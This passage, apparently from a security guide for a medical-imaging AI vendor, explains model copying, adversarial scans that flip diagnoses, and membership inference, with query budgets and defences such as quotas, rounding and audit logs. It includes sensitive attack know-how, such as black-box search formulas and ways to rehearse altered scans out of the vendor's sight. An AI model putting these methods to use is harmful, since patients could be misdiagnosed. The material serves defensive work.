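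Either way, the copy misclassified most images. PathMNIST has nine classes (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Attack Success Rate*), so guessing evenly among them would be right about 11% of the time. Wang and Luan are right that the copy learned something, but it was too inaccurate to use for diagnosis.

More queries do not necessarily make up for unsuitable images. Raj's team also tested an attack that generates its own images, using it against a model for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. With 500,000 queries the copy reached 12.86%, hardly better than guessing, while the team's own method reached 74.85% with 5,000 real photographs. A vendor should therefore expect the most dangerous copying to come from its customers, because they have plenty of suitable scans.

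Heat maps make a model easier to copy. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes an attack that needed fewer queries when it used explanations than when it used predictions alone.

### What an attacker can do with a copy

Avoiding fees is the simplest motive that Tramèr's team lists. Copying the model saves money only if it costs less than the subscription, and a hospital that diagnosed patients with an unapproved copy would take a serious legal risk. A competitor has more to gain, because it could use the model's answers to develop its own product without paying experts to label as many scans.

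A copy also gives the attacker white-box access to a model that behaves much like the target. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues were the first to use a copy to prepare adversarial examples. The attacker alters an image until the copy gives a wrong result, then submits the image to the real service, hoping the target will also get it wrong. Transferability measures how often it does. Because the attacker searches for the alteration on their own computer, the vendor's quotas and logs don't cover the search, and the endpoint may receive only the finished scan.

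A copy can also help with model inversion, as the substitute in SMILE did, but a weak copy may reveal very little by itself. Wang and Luan tried to reconstruct images, apparently from their 36.32% copy, and trained another network on the reconstructions. That network reached 20.18%, which suggests that the images kept little of what distinguishes one tissue from another.

An imitation is probably least useful for membership inference, because a copy trained on hard labels for other people's scans is unlikely to learn the small differences in confidence that the attack relies on. An exact copy is more dangerous. Tramèr's team found that kernel logistic regression models store training records among their parameters, so anyone who extracts such a model recovers significant information about those records.

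### Would an attacker just use an open model?

Open medical models give attackers less reason to copy one. RadFormer and CheXagent were both public before anyone copied them, and an attacker who only wants a tolerable chest X-ray model can download one. An attacker may not need a copy to prepare altered scans either. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, used four public image encoders to prepare altered medical images, which then misled closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without copying them first. The attack was less effective against the closed models, scoring 0.75 out of 1 against the open model Qwen2.5-VL but less than 0.5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now out of date, and neither was a dedicated radiology product.

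Open resources often come with conditions. The *GBCU LicenseAgreement*, which covers the gallbladder images, forbids commercial use without written approval. That could stop an honest company from building a product on the images, but it is unlikely to deter someone willing to copy a paid service.

Open models can also make copying easier by giving the attacker a better starting point. The closest copy of CheXagent began with most of its design, and if a commercial model is built on a public encoder, the attacker could need to solve only for the model's last layer. An open model alone doesn't show an attacker which scans this particular service gets wrong.

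The commercial risk depends on how much better the vendor's model is than the free ones. A vendor can measure this by running the best open model on its own test scans. If the two perform about equally, a thief gains little by copying the product, and the main reason to prevent copying is to stop attackers from using the copy to prepare altered scans.

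## Searching for altered scans that change the diagnosis

Some attackers want a wrong result for one scan, not the training data or a copy of the model. For example, they may want the model to classify a chest X-ray with pneumonia as clear. They use an adversarial example, which is a scan altered so slightly that a radiologist would read it the same way as the original.

### How a small change can flip the answer

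Let x be the scan, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the model's label for it. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, define an adversarial example as an image x + δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here δ is the change to the scan, and ε is the most that any pixel's value may change. On a scale of 256 grey levels, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of about eight levels. A targeted attack is harder because it has to make the model give one particular wrong label. On a chest X-ray, making the model miss pneumonia is easier than making it report a collapsed lung instead while leaving the other 12 findings unchanged.

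The limit on changes to the scan is meant to keep the correct diagnosis the same. If someone paints out a nodule and the model then reports no nodule, its output is correct for the altered image. The forged scan would deceive a radiologist too.

Small changes to a scan can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that shifting one pixel by 0.01 moves the model's logit for pneumonia by 0.0001. If the attacker shifts all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 X-ray in whichever direction lowers the logit, the total effect is about 5. That would take a logit of 2.5 to −2.5, and the probability of pneumonia from 0.92 to 0.08. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the logit by about 0.02, because most of the pixels' effects cancel out. The attacker therefore has to find the right direction for each pixel.

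### Searching with probabilities

A caller who sees probabilities can estimate the right direction, using a formula that Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give for attacks of this kind:

estimated direction = average over i of [(s(x + μuᵢ) − s(x)) / μ] × uᵢ

For a single finding, s can be its probability. Each uᵢ is a random pattern, and μ is a small number that makes the pattern faint. If adding one pattern lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.9200 to 0.9188, the attacker moves the scan towards that pattern, and away from any pattern that raises the probability. Averaging 50 patterns takes 51 queries for each step. Some attacks skip the averaging and keep any change that lowers the probability.

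These searches work only if the endpoint returns probabilities precise enough to show very small differences. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) says that the best of them need only dozens of queries. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports higher averages on two models that classify photographs. An existing attack called BruSLe needed 391 queries on one model and 1,509 on the other, while the paper's own attack needed 477 and 1,620. Both attacks could change individual pixels by any amount in that test.

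### Searching with hard labels

If the endpoint returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", most small changes to a scan leave the label unchanged. The attacker therefore works near the decision boundary, where the label flips. A typical search starts with an image that the model labels "no pneumonia", perhaps another patient's X-ray, and moves it towards the target scan until the label changes. Each query can halve the interval that contains the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker then tries other directions and keeps those in which the boundary is closer to the target scan.

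Newer hard-label attacks can need far fewer queries than the thousands reported by Dashtbani's team. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed a photograph model's label within 50 queries for 55% of images and within 500 for 92%, altering each pixel by at most 13 grey levels. With the same limit, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of photographs against four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. The successful attacks on these services took about 20 queries on average.

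Those results count any wrong label as a success. This makes the attack easier on a model with 1,000 categories, because many are as similar as two breeds of dog. Forcing a particular wrong label takes longer. Yuan's team succeeded 40% of the time on photographs with 5,000 queries, even though they allowed changes of up to 51 grey levels, which would probably be obvious on an X-ray. The success rate rose to 77% when the attacker had 30 example images of the chosen category instead of one. A hospital has plenty of such images for any common disease.

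### Preparing the scan on another model

An altered scan prepared using a copy of the model, or any similar model, may also fool the target. The attacker then needs only one query, which someone else can send. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that in an early test by Papernot's team, over 84% of the images prepared using a copy misled the service.

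A second model can also shorten a hard-label search. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* by Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), the attack needed 10,000 queries to reduce the average change to a photograph to a certain size. When it used directions from two similar models, it reached almost the same size in 2,000 queries.

The table shows how long some of these query counts would take to reach on one account in the example service, at the hospital's normal peak of 300 queries a day. All the tests used photographs.

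| What the attacker sees and wants | Source | Success | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities; any wrong label | *GreedyPixel*, for BruSLe | 99% | 391 and 1,509 on average | 1 and 5 days |
| Hard labels; any wrong label | Liu and colleagues | 55% | Up to 50 | 4 hours |
| Hard labels; any wrong label | Liu and colleagues | 92% | Up to 500 | 2 days |
| Hard labels; one chosen label | Yuan and colleagues | 40% | Up to 5,000 | 17 days |

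Hiding the probabilities still makes an attacker's work harder, but a vendor can't count on it to push the cost into the thousands.

### What happened with medical images

Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to medicine's attention. In 2018 they attacked models that classified eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, and with full access to the models' parameters they reduced accuracy to zero. Their 2019 article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, focused on who might have a motive for such attacks, and pointed to medical billing. Other researchers have since reported similar failures. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a brain-tumour model whose accuracy fell from 87% to below 12%.

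In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays in a less obvious way than adding noise. They passed each X-ray through an image generator that also takes a text prompt, and adjusted an invented word in the prompt until the classifier failed on the regenerated X-ray. The AUCs of three models that look for 15 chest conditions fell from between 0.78 and 0.83 on the original X-rays to between 0.44 and 0.49 on the altered ones, slightly worse than guessing. The attack needs the classifier's gradients, so an ordinary caller could not run it directly.

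A clinician gave the same reading before and after the change for 95.9% of images in the single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In the remaining 26.2% of multi-disease images, the generator may have changed the disease itself, so the model's new answer may have been right. Pal's team calls this an initial assessment and wants several radiologists to repeat it.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, report that 80.1% of their images fooled seven chest X-ray models, but this figure is weak evidence about altered scans. They edited the findings in radiology reports and used a generator to produce 14,360 new X-rays from the edited text. The method puts no limit on how far an image can differ from the patient's real X-ray. For most of the images, the edit added a second disease, and a model passed only if it ranked both diseases above all others. The models'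 average AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 on real X-rays, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 on the generated ones. These uniformly low scores suggest that many of the generated X-rays didn't clearly show the diseases in the text. CoRPA is more useful as a stress test than as a measure of what an attacker could do to a particular patient's scan.

The test by Ghosh and colleagues comes closer to a real attack because it didn't need the parameters of its targets, which were vision-language models that answer questions about an image in words. The attack changed the image by up to 16 grey levels, and only in background areas away from the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis. In one example, the report on a brain MRI changed from mentioning a possible tumour to describing a normal scan.

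A language model scored how far each of 1,000 images had pushed the answer towards a wrong but plausible diagnosis. Of two specialised medical models, the attack scored 0.68 out of 1 against BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.39 against MedVLM-R1, so medical training alone did not determine how well a model resisted. Reducing the limit on pixel changes to four grey levels cut the score against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.48 to 0.33. Three medical interns rated the images as better preserved than those from two older attacks, but that is an easier test to pass than going unnoticed in a radiologist's daily work.

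### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

An altered scan can do harm only if it enters a real patient's examination. If someone submits it from their own account, the wrong answer harms nobody. Pal's team suggests that an attacker could alter the image before it reaches the model, break into the systems that process images, or change the data in transit between systems.

An intruder with that much access usually has simpler options. The IntelePACS flaw lets attackers change or delete whole studies, and anyone who can write to the results can replace the model's answer without touching the scan. A result can also come back within minutes, leaving little time for hundreds of queries about a new scan. A ready-made pattern that works on many scans would make that search unnecessary, and Pal's team cites research showing that such patterns exist. A clinic that sends its own images to an insurer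 can take as long as it likes to alter them.

The change also has to survive processing, because hospital systems convert, resize and sometimes compress images, which can blur fine patterns. In one of Pal's tests, JPEG compression raised the AUC under attack only from 0.444 to 0.465, and smoothing raised it to 0.458. Defences such as added noise weakened Ghosh's attack more, lowering its score from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on another. Compression is therefore an unreliable obstacle, particularly when the attacker has access to the endpoint, because a change that works there has already survived the service's own resizing and conversion.

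The radiologist is the strongest obstacle to this attack. Pal found that the clinician's reading rarely changed in the one-disease test, so a radiologist who reads the scan would probably still reach the right diagnosis. The danger is greatest where software acts before a person looks at the scan, or where no person looks at all. A triage tool that misses a brain haemorrhage could leave the scan waiting in the queue for hours. A busy radiologist might also look less carefully at a scan that the model has called normal.

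| Who might gain | What the altered scan would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic that bills for treatment | Make an insurer's model confirm a disease | Any doctor who checks the scan sees no disease |
| A patient or clinic in a hurry | Move the scan up an automated queue | The radiologist finds nothing urgent, and repeated cases attract attention |
| A saboteur | Hide an urgent finding from a triage tool | The saboteur needs access to the hospital's systems, and the radiologist still sees the finding later |
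| A competitor | Embarrass the vendor with scans that its model misreads | Very little, since an ordinary account is enough |

The case for these motives is based more on incentives than on known incidents. Finlayson and colleagues based their argument on how medical billing already works, and Pal's team says an attacker could theoretically hide diseases or cause false alarms. Real cases would be hard to document because a successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. For most attackers, submitting a false invoice or stealing a password is less work than creating an adversarial example. Insurers that let a model approve claims without a doctor's review have the most reason to worry.

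### Rehearsing in private

These obstacles matter less if the attacker can query the service without limit. The attacker can then test altered scans until one works and place only that scan in a patient's examination, so the hospital never sees the failed attempts.

Testing altered images on the endpoint is especially valuable when they were prepared on another model, because such images often fail on the target. Suppose each candidate has a 40% chance of working. An attacker without access to the endpoint has to pick one untested. With ten queries, an attacker can test ten candidates, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, if they succeed or fail independently. The true figure would be lower, since some scans are hard to alter whatever the method, but the attacker would know whether any candidate worked before risking a real attack.

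All 40 hospitals in the example service use the same model, so an attacker could use an account stolen from one hospital to test altered scans meant for another. A trial account or a forgotten test copy would also work if it runs the same version and prepares images in the same way. An altered scan that worked one week may fail the next if the model has been updated.

A long search leaves a series of nearly identical images in the vendor's logs, which the vendor can look for when auditing queries. A search that submits only ten candidate images leaves much less evidence, and an attacker who has copied the model can do most of the search offline.

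### Training on altered scans

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. At each step of training, the vendor attacks the current model, finds a harmful change for each training image and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where f_θ(x + δ) is now the model's predicted probability and L is the loss for the correct label y. Ordinary training minimises the loss on x alone.

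Adversarial training can work very well against the kinds of changes used in the training. On small photographs, Yuan's targeted hard-label attack, given 5,000 queries, succeeded 81.0% of the time against an ordinary model and 5.7% against an adversarially trained one. The benefit was smaller in Pal's study. When altered X-rays made up 75% of the adversarial training mix, the AUC under the generator attack rose from 0.444 to 0.536, still far below the 0.799 the model had achieved on untouched X-rays. An image generator doesn't have to keep the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, so a model trained to resist small pixel changes may have little protection against it.

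Dashtbani's and Javeri's teams both warn that the method can make a model less accurate on unaltered images, and attacking every training image takes a lot of extra computation. This loss of accuracy matters more in radiology than with photographs, because some diseases show up only as faint patterns, and a model that has learned to ignore faint changes may miss them. The method may also make model inversion easier.

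Suppose that 5% of the example service's 12,000 daily studies show pneumonia, and that adversarial training lowers the share the model detects from 90% to 87%. The model would then miss 18 more cases a day, while the attack it was trained to resist might never happen. Adversarial training is probably not worthwhile for a tool whose results a radiologist always checks. It is easier to justify for a model that automatically sorts the queue or approves claims, but the vendor should first measure the drop in detection on its own scans, separately for each finding.

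## Limiting how many queries are answered and how much each answer says

Query limits work against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of answers. Membership inference can work with a single answer, so a vendor that wants to hinder it has to change what the answer contains. Both measures also affect hospitals, which limits how strict the vendor can be.

### Setting a rate limit and a quota

A rate limit caps the number of queries in a short interval. Vendors often implement it as a token bucket. The service keeps a stock of tokens for each account and takes one for every query. When the stock runs out, the service delays or refuses the next query. The vendor sets the capacity b, the most tokens an account can hold, and the refill rate r, how fast new tokens arrive. In any period of length t, the service answers at most b + r × t queries from the account.

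Suppose 60 of a hospital's 300 daily studies arrive in its busiest hour, or one a minute on average. A refill rate of two tokens a minute would cover that hour comfortably, and a capacity of 20 would let a scanner that has just reconnected send 20 saved studies at once. But the same settings allow 2,900 queries in a day, almost ten times what the hospital needs.

A quota closes that gap by capping the total over a longer period. A quota of 400 a day is a third above this hospital's normal peak, which leaves room for repeated X-rays and unusually busy days.

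An attacker who needs 5,000 answers can collect them in 8 minutes 20 seconds if the service allows ten queries a second and has no quota. The token bucket described above would extend this to about 41 hours, and the quota would extend it to 12.5 days. With ten accounts, the attacker could finish in 1.25 days under the same quota, and the vendor could catch this only by examining the accounts' queries together.

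An intruder on a stolen account has fewer queries available if the hospital is still using it, because both draw on the same quota. If the quota is 400 a day and the hospital sends 300 real studies, only 100 queries remain, so 5,000 would take 50 days. If the intruder takes more, the service starts refusing real scans and somebody at the hospital is likely to complain. This protection depends on fitting the quota to each hospital's volume. If a clinic that sends 30 studies a day also had a quota of 400, an intruder could use 370 queries a day without causing any real scans to be refused.

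A daily quota of 400 queries that resets at midnight allows 800 within a few minutes, half on each side of the reset. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this. All the servers that run the model need to share one count. The quota should count images rather than studies, because a DICOM study can contain many images and the model may give an answer for each.

### Published attacks against a quota of 400

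Some attacks need only a day or two of queries. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries for Square Attack, an older method that uses the model's output probabilities and aims to produce any wrong label. Square Attack succeeded on 99.8% of photographs.

An attacker who sees only hard labels usually needs far more queries to force one chosen label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that this usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries. But starting from a pattern prepared on CLIP, a public image model, the paper's attack cut the average for one existing method from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the photographs took 12 queries or fewer, so a quota low enough to stop an average attack could still miss half of the successful ones.

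Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested an attack that could make 500 queries for each altered image, with the model returning only an outline of the nodule. The attack lowered the average overlap between the model's outline and the radiologist's from 0.76 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a worst case, because the attack used the radiologist's outline to measure its progress, and a real attacker might not have one. A general-purpose attack with the same 500 queries lowered the overlap by only 0.01.

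In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) carried out membership inference with one query per image, even though the target model returned only hard labels. Earlier label-only attacks had used about 10, 700 or 6,000 queries per image.

The table divides each count by the quota. It assumes that the attacker can use the whole quota.

| Attack | Source | Queries | Days of quota, one account | Days of quota, ten accounts |
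|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one patient, from hard labels | Peng and colleagues | 1 | Less than 0.01 | Less than 0.01 |
| Altered image, any wrong label, from probabilities | *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* | 401 on average | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Altered scan, wrong outline, from masks | Dietrich and McShannon | 500 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
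| Altered image, from hard labels, with a prepared start | *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* | 2,350 on average | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| The same without the prepared start | *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* | 10,522 on average | 26 | 2.6 |
| Model inversion for one target, SMILE | Li and colleagues | 3,500 | 8.75 | 0.9 |
| Model inversion for one target, RLB-MI | Li and colleagues | 80,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Copying the model, from hard labels | Raj and colleagues | 5,000 | 12.5 | 1.25 |

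The quota does not prevent a membership test on one patient, since even submitting the 500 comparison images for RMIA would take little more than a day.

The quota delays copying but doesn't prevent it. Twelve days is not long for a competitor with a one-year contract, and a client hospital can collect as many answers through its ordinary work. No quota that allows normal hospital use can stop that. The delay is still useful if somebody examines the logs during those days. Trial accounts can have a much lower quota because no patient depends on them. At 20 queries a day, 5,000 queries would take 250 days.

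### Surges, retries and re-reads

After a major accident or during an epidemic, the example hospital might send 600 studies in a day. A strict quota would leave 200 of them without a result. If 5% of those patients had pneumonia and the model normally detects 90% of cases, nine patients would lose a correct warning.

The effect of refusing a query depends on how the hospital uses the model. The scan is still in the PACS, so a radiologist who reads every X-ray loses some help but can still make the diagnosis. If the model is used for triage, an urgent scan would stay in its ordinary place in the queue. A refusal is more dangerous when staff aren't told about it, because they may take a missing alert to mean that the model found nothing. The gateway should therefore mark every refused study as "not analysed" and alert the hospital before the quota runs out.

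Instead of refusing queries after the 400th, the service could return only a yes or no for each finding until the next day. The hospital would still get its warnings, and the attacker would learn less from each extra query. To stop this becoming a way around the quota, the vendor could refuse all queries after the 800th each day and let a named person at the hospital raise that limit for 24 hours. An attacker who used all 800 every day would still collect 5,000 hard labels in just over six days, so the vendor would need to phone the hospital about repeated surges.

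Retries after ordinary connection faults can use up the quota without any new patients. If a connection drops after the model has run, the gateway has no confirmation that the service received the study, so it sends the study again. The service can avoid this problem by storing each answer with a hash of the image. When the same hospital sends the same image again, the service returns the stored answer without running the model or counting a query, and an attacker learns nothing new. Retries should still count towards the rate limit, and the gateway should wait longer after each failure so that 40 gateways don't overwhelm a service that has just recovered.

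Hospitals may also want to re-read old scans after the vendor improves the model. A year's archive could hold 109,500 studies, which would take three years at the 100 queries a day left over from clinical work. Raising the hospital's quota would be risky, since that many queries exceeds almost every count in the table. The vendor can instead set up a separate batch job with its own credential, a fixed list of studies and an end date. It should confirm the request with someone it already knows at the hospital, because someone trying to copy the model would also ask for a large batch.

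### Rounding the probabilities

Rounding removes less information about membership than one might expect. In the earlier membership example, the service returned 0.924 for the X-ray. The table shows how strongly that answer points to membership when the service makes it less precise.

| Answer the caller sees | How many times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data |
|---|---|
| 0.924 | 55 |
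| 0.92 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
| "High", meaning 0.80 or above | 4 |
| "Yes", meaning above 0.50 | 1.02 |

Rounding the model's score to two decimals leaves most of the signal an attacker could use, and even rounding to one decimal leaves enough to matter for this patient. Reporting only high, medium or low protects the patient considerably better, and a plain "yes" reveals almost nothing if the attacker submits the X-ray unchanged.

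The evidence on copying is similar. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities from simple classification models and repeated their attack. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, so BigML, which already rounded to five, got no protection against this attack from its rounding. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

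Rounding scores probably helps most against attackers searching for altered scans that fool the model. At two decimals, the 0.9200 and 0.9188 in the earlier example both appear as 0.92, so the attacker has to try stronger patterns or switch to a hard-label method. The hospital loses almost no useful information, since no radiologist would treat 0.9241 differently from 0.92. Rounding to two decimals is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough to protect the privacy of patients whose scans were used to train the model.

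### Yes-or-no answers

For a chest X-ray, the shortest safe answer is a yes or no for each finding, since returning only the top class would hide a second disease.

Returning only labels greatly increases the number of queries needed to make an exact copy. With labels alone, Tramèr's team needed an average of 827 queries to match simple two-class models on over 99% of inputs, and 108,200 to come about as close to small neural networks. Sending 108,200 queries would take 270 days under the quota. But an attacker may be satisfied with a much less exact copy, such as Raj's gallbladder copy, which took only 5,000 hard labels. Hard-label searches for altered images also now need fewer queries, for example when they begin from the prepared starting pattern.

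Peng's team showed how membership inference can work even when a service returns only hard labels. The attacker uses reference models to alter an image just enough that models trained without the original would probably misclassify the altered version. If the service still labels it correctly, the original was probably in the training data. This single query reveals more than an ordinary hard-label query because the answer is likely to depend on membership.

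On CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack found 5% of the members, and 96.2% of the images it flagged were members. The team tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so the attack correctly flagged about 50 members and wrongly flagged about two non-members. If only one in ten of the people tested were members, about 74% of positive results would be correct at the same error rates. The attacker also needs a large set of images like those in the training data, and Peng's study did not include medical scans. Hard labels therefore still make membership tests harder and less certain, but a vendor can't claim they prevent them.

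### Heat maps, embeddings and masks

The vendor should remove embeddings from the clinical answer, because no radiologist reads them and an embedding can identify the patient whose scan produced it. Heat maps are harder to remove because they show the radiologist where to look, but they also strengthen membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. A short location such as "right lower lung" serves much of the same purpose. If radiologists need the full map, the service could supply it only when one of them opens a study and asks for it, with a separate quota of perhaps 30 a day.

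A segmentation product can't reduce its output in this way, because the hospital is paying for the mask. Each pixel is a hard label, but together the pixels give an attacker's search almost continuous feedback. The attacker can see the outline move slightly after each change to the scan, whereas a single yes-or-no answer often stays the same. This may be why 500 queries were enough in the thyroid study.

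Dietrich and McShannon also tested defences that blur, rescale or add noise to the scan before the model reads it. Their stronger attack reduced overlap by 0.29, and these defences recovered between 0.08 and 0.10 of that loss. None gave a statistically significant improvement against the other attack, which altered the frequencies in the image. The attacker prepared the scans without these defences in place, so someone who could query the defended service might do better.

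The researchers call the effect on unaltered scans negligible, since the average overlap fell by at most 0.003. But with the blurring defence, the model drew larger outlines. The share of the outlined area that was actually nodule fell from 0.81 to 0.76, while the share of the nodule inside the outline rose from 0.76 to 0.81. This could affect measurements of nodule growth, particularly if the vendor switches the defence on between two scans.

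### Adding noise to the answers

A vendor can also add a small amount of random noise to each probability. If the noise is new each time, a caller can reduce it by submitting the same scan repeatedly and averaging the answers. A hundred repeats reduce the noise to a tenth of its size and use a quarter of the daily quota. Returning a stored answer for a repeated image prevents this, but a slightly altered copy would still get new noise.

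Noise does the most harm near a decision threshold. If a triage tool raises an alert at 0.50 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a scan scored 0.55 before noise would fail to trigger an alert about 16% of the time. The vendor could add noise only where it doesn't change the label, but this doesn't stop hard-label attacks, which use only the label. Peng's team confirmed this when they found that MemGuard, a defence that alters the probabilities to confuse membership tests, was ineffective against their attack.

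Some defences change the model's answers in ways designed to make a copy less accurate. Raj's team tested three of them on a simplified version of its gallbladder model. Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) alters the probabilities so that a copy learns in the wrong direction, while Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) steers it in a direction the vendor chooses. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives misleading answers to queries that look unlike the model's training images. The table gives the accuracy of the original and of copies made using three methods of choosing queries.

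| Model | No defence | MAD | AM | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, queries it was least sure about | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, queries chosen for variety | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

Only four of the nine defended copies were less accurate than their undefended counterparts, and the other five were more accurate. The defences probably didn't help the attacker, because the test set has only 122 images and differences of a few points could easily be chance. An attacker can try several ways of choosing queries and keep the most accurate copy. That copy would be 75.40% accurate without a defence and 72.95% accurate against AM, the most successful of the three defences. Against MAD and GRAD², it would be more accurate than without any defence.

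The harm to patients is easier to see. MAD made the original model misclassify 11 more of the 122 images, GRAD² three more and AM one more. AM caused the fewest extra errors, but it works by recognising unusual queries, and a client hospital copying the model would send the same kind of scans as every other hospital. If the attackers saw only the top class, as elsewhere in the study, the defences could affect them only by changing that class, which is also the answer a doctor would use. A radiology vendor has no good reason to use this kind of defence on clinical queries.

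### What hospitals use the probabilities for

Hospitals want different alert thresholds. An emergency department might want an alert for a collapsed lung at a probability of 0.30, because missing one is dangerous, while a screening clinic might prefer 0.70 to avoid false alarms. The service can store each hospital's thresholds and return only yes or no, but it must not let callers choose a threshold with each query. Otherwise, a caller could halve the possible range each time and find the probability to within a thousandth in ten queries. Threshold changes should go through the hospital's administrator and take effect the next day.

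Hospitals also need probabilities to check calibration, for example that about 80% of patients given a probability of 0.80 have the disease. A model can lose its calibration when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients. The vendor could do the check by storing the exact probabilities, comparing them with diagnoses the hospital supplies later, and returning a table of averages for groups of patients. The hospital would have to share diagnoses and trust the vendor's arithmetic. A hospital that wants to do its own check could have a separate account that returns probabilities to two decimal places for an agreed sample of scans.

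For the example service, yes-or-no findings with a rating of high, medium or low would be a reasonable default, though this may not suit every hospital.

### Charging for each query

Charging an ordinary price per query does little to deter attackers. Li's team puts the price of a commercial face recognition query at $0.001 or more, so 100,000 queries could cost as little as $100. Tramèr's team copied four models on Amazon for between 3 and 15 cents each. Radiology services can charge much more, but even at $1 a study, 5,000 answers would cost $5,000, which may be less than paying radiologists to label the same number of scans. If the attacker uses a stolen account, the hospital is billed instead.

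The service could instead require callers to spend computing time. It sends the caller a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve but only one calculation to check, and runs the model after receiving the solution. If the gateway takes two seconds to solve each puzzle, 300 studies a day need ten minutes of computing. Solving 5,000 puzzles takes less than three hours, or under two minutes on 100 rented processors, so a puzzle of fixed difficulty adds little protection beyond a quota.

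A puzzle that gets harder as the day's queries add up could replace the fixed cut-off at 400. If its difficulty doubled after the 400th query and again after every further 100, the last studies in a surge of 600 would wait about eight seconds each, which hardly matters clinically. One processor could get through about 1,170 queries in a day, and 100 processors about 1,800. The hospital would no longer lose results in an emergency, but an attacker with 100 processors could collect 5,000 answers in less than three days instead of 12.5.

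## Logging queries and spotting an attack

A quota slows an attack, but that helps only if somebody notices the attack before it finishes. Noticing it requires a query audit, in which the vendor records queries and examines them, individually and together, for signs of an attack.

### What to record

| Field | What the vendor stores | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Account, machine credential and network address | Shows which credential to cut off |
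| Time | When the query arrived and when the answer left | Reveals bursts, and accounts that act in step |
| Study | A code in place of the study number, and whether it matched an order | Ties the query to a real examination |
| Exact image | A hash of the pixels | Recognises a retry even if the header has changed |
| Image fingerprint or embedding | A short description that stays similar when the image changes slightly | Finds near-duplicates |
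| Kind of scan | Body part, view, image size and scanner model | Finds images the model was never meant to read |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Shows which altered scans might still work |
| Answer | The full probabilities, and the fields the caller received | Shows what an attacker could have learned |

If the log stores eight-digit study numbers as plain hashes, a thief can hash all 100 million possible numbers in minutes and look for matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this as long as the vendor keeps the secret on another system.

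Logging an embedding of each query takes little storage. A 768-number embedding is about 3 kB, so 12,000 queries a day add up to roughly 37 MB. Storing the X-rays themselves, at around 10 MB each, would take 120 GB a day.

Protecting privacy is harder, because the log shows what the model found in every scan from every hospital, along with the exact probabilities that rounding hides from callers. Its embeddings may also identify patients, as Bajar's embeddings of brain scans did. The vendor should therefore store the log separately from the service and let analysts open individual records only for an investigation. Nobody should be able to edit past entries, because an intruder with an administrator's account could otherwise erase the evidence.

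How long the vendor should keep the log depends on the slowest attack it wants to catch. Under a quota of 400 queries a day, 30 days of records cover up to 12,000 queries from one account, more than any attack in the previous section's table uses except RLB-MI. After 30 days, the vendor could delete the embeddings and exact probabilities but keep the callers, times and daily totals for a year. When it opens an investigation, it should stop deleting the relevant records. The law may also set a minimum retention period.

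### Spread of distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is a method for detecting model extraction from the distances between one caller's images. For each new image, it finds the most similar earlier image that received the same label and records the distance between the two. Among ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks generate artificial images a fixed step away from earlier ones, which puts spikes in the curve. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates a statistic between 0 and 1 that falls as the distances depart from a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the statistic is below a chosen threshold.

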